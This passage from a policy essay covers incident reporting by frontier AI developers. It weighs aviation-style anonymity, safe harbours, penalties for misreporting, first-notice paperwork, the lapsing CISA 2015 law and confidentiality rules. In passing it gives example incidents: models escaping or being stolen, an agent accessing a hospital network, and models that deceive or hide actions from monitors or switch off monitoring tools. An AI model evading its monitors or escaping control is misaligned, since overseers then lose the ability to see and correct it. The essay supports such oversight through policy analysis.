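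The scheme has received more than 2.3 million reports, according to its NASA newsletter, *CALLBACK*, and now receives over 10,000 in a typical month. It has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Some pilots presumably report because they want the waiver in case the FAA has noticed their mistake, but NASA still gets the information.

It is much harder to tell how many accidents this has prevented. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that NASA does not verify the reports and leaves investigation to the proper authorities. The reference entry *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns that the reports are not a statistically valid sample, although people often treat them as one. If reports of runway mix-ups doubled, pilots might be making more mistakes or just reporting more of them. Aviation is therefore good evidence that a credible promise produces candid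 reports, but weaker evidence that the reports make flying safer.

### Why six companies cannot hide

A report about an escaped frontier model is hard to anonymise because only a handful of companies could have written it, whereas thousands of pilots could have written a report about turning onto the wrong taxiway. If there are six candidates, three yes-or-no clues can be enough to identify the author, because three such answers distinguish up to eight possibilities. A report that mentions an unreleased model, a hacking test and a rented data centre gives three such clues. Competitors can identify the author more easily than outsiders because each can rule itself out.

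Removing more identifying details would often remove the lesson too. Delaying release or combining several companies' incidents into one account would help a little, but a warning about a flaw that everyone shares cannot be held back for a year until there are enough similar cases.

Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymize and combine their reports so that no company suffers for finding problems. This would work for common events, because a yearly total of 480 escapes reveals little about any one developer. But if the report showed a single stolen model, journalists could probably work out which developer it came from.

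Anonymity is more realistic for employees than for companies. A large developer has hundreds of engineers, so one of them could report a near miss to an outside body and name the company without revealing her own identity, unless only a few people knew about the incident. This would be closer to aviation's reporting system than anonymous company reports are, since aviation's reporters are also individuals.

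### A safe harbour for what?

A developer that cannot report anonymously may still report candidly if the law limits what others can do with the report. Kolt and colleagues suggest copying safe harbours from environmental and financial regulation. GovAI's proposal to pilot them seems wise, because nobody has tested one with frontier AI developers.

A careless pilot risks her own life and gains almost nothing, but a careless AI company may save money and release its model sooner. Pardoning anything reported within ten days would let a developer run badly secured tests and avoid punishment by reporting each failure. The law should therefore bar prosecutors and people suing the company from using the report as evidence, but still let them prove the same facts from the company's logs, emails and witnesses.

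Aviation's exclusions are also worth copying, so that protection would cover a near miss the developer did not intend but not an attack that shut down a hospital. The five-year condition would need changing, because a company that runs thousands of agents will have repeated incidents even if it is careful. A better condition would require the developer to have made the repairs it promised after its last incident.

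Who receives a report matters as much as the legal wording. Pilots, for example, send their reports to an agency that cannot fine them. A promise not to use reports against developers would be harder to believe from the Super Intelligence Force, which has close links to the FTC and federal prosecutors, than from a technical office at NIST.

A safe harbour can't protect a company's reputation once the public learns what happened. If a developer's model has attacked an organization, the safe harbour also shouldn't delay the developer's notice to that organization, which may have good reason to sue.

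### False reports and early mistakes

NASA can accept unverified reports because it mostly uses them to spot hazards for others to investigate. An official deciding whether a model is safe to keep running needs more reliable information. Kolt and colleagues recommend legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and the use of regulator-approved auditors to help detect it.

Penalties deter lies better than omissions. A developer risks prosecution if it claims its weights are safe when its security staff know that somebody has copied them, and an employee speaks up. It would risk much less by filing two vague but accurate sentences, and all three state laws allow a report that short. A law could address vagueness by listing the facts a report must include, so that leaving one out is a violation.

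Punishing honest errors would delay reports. In the first hours of a break-in, a developer may believe an intruder reached two machines and learn later that it was 40. If the first figure could lead to a fine for negligence, the developer's lawyers would hold the report until the investigation ended. A fair rule would punish a developer for a wrong first figure only if it knew the figure was wrong or failed to correct it after learning the truth.

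### Paperwork during an emergency

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, argues that if a deadline assumes a company has already found the root cause of an incident, the company will either send an unreliable report or take people away from other work to finish it. The paper also observes that requiring reports does not give anyone the capacity to respond to them.

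Duplicate reports to state, federal and European offices make this worse. If six offices each want a two-hour call on the first day, somebody who understands the attack has to spend 12 hours on calls.

The short first notice that Arnold and Llerena suggest could fit in a text message: "Since about 2 a.m. an agent of ours has had access to a hospital network in Ohio. We are shutting it down. Call this number." Several governments could accept the same notice because nothing in it depends on a particular legal definition. The fuller report that follows can provide the information each law requires.

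This remedy works only if the second report is required, as it is under Europe's Code of Practice but not under the three state laws.

The Forum would also keep most near misses out of mandatory reports. It argues that broad triggers bury important signals and that voluntary channels suit early warnings better. Its members are among the companies that would have to report, so it has an interest in narrow duties. But no official is known to have received a warning before the Hugging Face break-in. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting each have limitations when used alone. A short list of events that companies must report, with a voluntary channel for others, would address the Forum's concern about volume without leaving every near miss to the company's discretion.

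The Forum argues more convincingly that companies would share less with each other if describing a jailbreak to another developer automatically created a duty to report it to a regulator. The duty should depend on what happened, not on whether the company has told a competitor about it.

### Public records and the 2015 law

Journalists, competitors and foreign agents can request documents from American public bodies. The three state AI laws exempt incident reports from such requests, and the exemption is easy to justify while a reported weakness remains unfixed. But it can hide an agency's failure to act, and it does not stop hackers from stealing the reports.

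At federal level, the main protection for shared cyber information is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. (Its usual abbreviation, CISA 2015, invites confusion with the agency.) It covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", such as the network address an attacker used and the filter that blocks it. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), a law firm's note, describes what a company gets when it shares such information:

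- protection from antitrust claims over sharing with other private companies, and from some other claims, including over monitoring its own systems;
- exemption from federal, state and local public-records laws;
- continued legal privilege and trade-secret protection for what it has shared;
- limits on federal agencies' use of the information, which must be for cybersecurity purposes.

The act suits a warning about stolen passwords. It less clearly covers a developer's report that its model deceived its monitors or scored unusually well on a hacking test, because neither is obviously a threat indicator or a defence. It also protects voluntary sharing and does not require anyone to report. Congress would therefore need to write separate protections into a law on AI incidents.

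Even the existing protection has lapsed twice. The act first expired on October 1, 2025, during a government shutdown, and Congress revived it in November, but only until January 30, 2026. After another brief lapse, Congress extended it to September 30. A stopgap spending bill then extended it into December, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has held up a long-term renewal over free-speech concerns.

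The act's current extension ends on December 11, 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House has passed an annual defence bill that would renew the act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, and that 35 business associations support the renewal. The Senate had not passed its version by early December. On December 3, its majority leader was still negotiating a package that might include the defence bill, according to *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill* (Richman, 2026).

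Industry groups argue that another lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, and say the administration itself has tied the project to the act's protections. There is little evidence for their concern, as Computer Weekly reports that the lapse in autumn 2025 appears to have had only a limited effect on sharing. A permanent end could be more damaging, because companies may have expected Congress to restore the law after that lapse, as it did. Repeated short extensions also make it hard for a company's lawyers to approve a sharing arrangement meant to last for years.

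### Reports that go nowhere

Confidentiality rules can also keep information from people who need it. Arnold and Llerena criticize state laws that restrict officials from passing on what they learn about companies' internal use of models. They point out that most of the burden of reporting comes from writing the report, so a state that cannot forward it imposes that burden without getting most of the benefit. For example, a summary sent to an emergency office in Illinois might reveal that an unreleased model has learned to hide its actions from monitors. The office could do little about that, but federal security officials might test the model.

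One way to limit the harm is to share the lesson from a report without sharing the full file. NASA withholds reporters' names and tells whoever can fix a hazard about it. A state office could likewise tell a federal agency that a developer's model can switch off a specific, commonly used monitoring tool, but withhold details of the company's network. In the most serious cases, the federal agency would need the full file, and the law could allow the state office to share it if the agency met the same security and confidentiality rules as the office.

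Arnold and Llerena also want governments to be able to warn the public and vulnerable companies where appropriate. After the Hugging Face break-in, academics, sceptics and employees of rival developers quickly asked many of the questions that investigators needed to answer, but only because OpenAI and Hugging Face had published something about it. GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require developers to routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry.

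Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the European Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements with them. Arnold and Llerena urge the United States to use this provision, because the European AI Office may soon hold information that American officials need for public safety. Under such an agreement, the AI Office could warn American officials within hours of learning about a theft like the hypothetical one of March 1, 2027. But the article doesn't require sharing, and companies might write more guarded reports to the EU if they expected American prosecutors to read them. An agreement that limited the use of the information to security purposes would reduce that risk.
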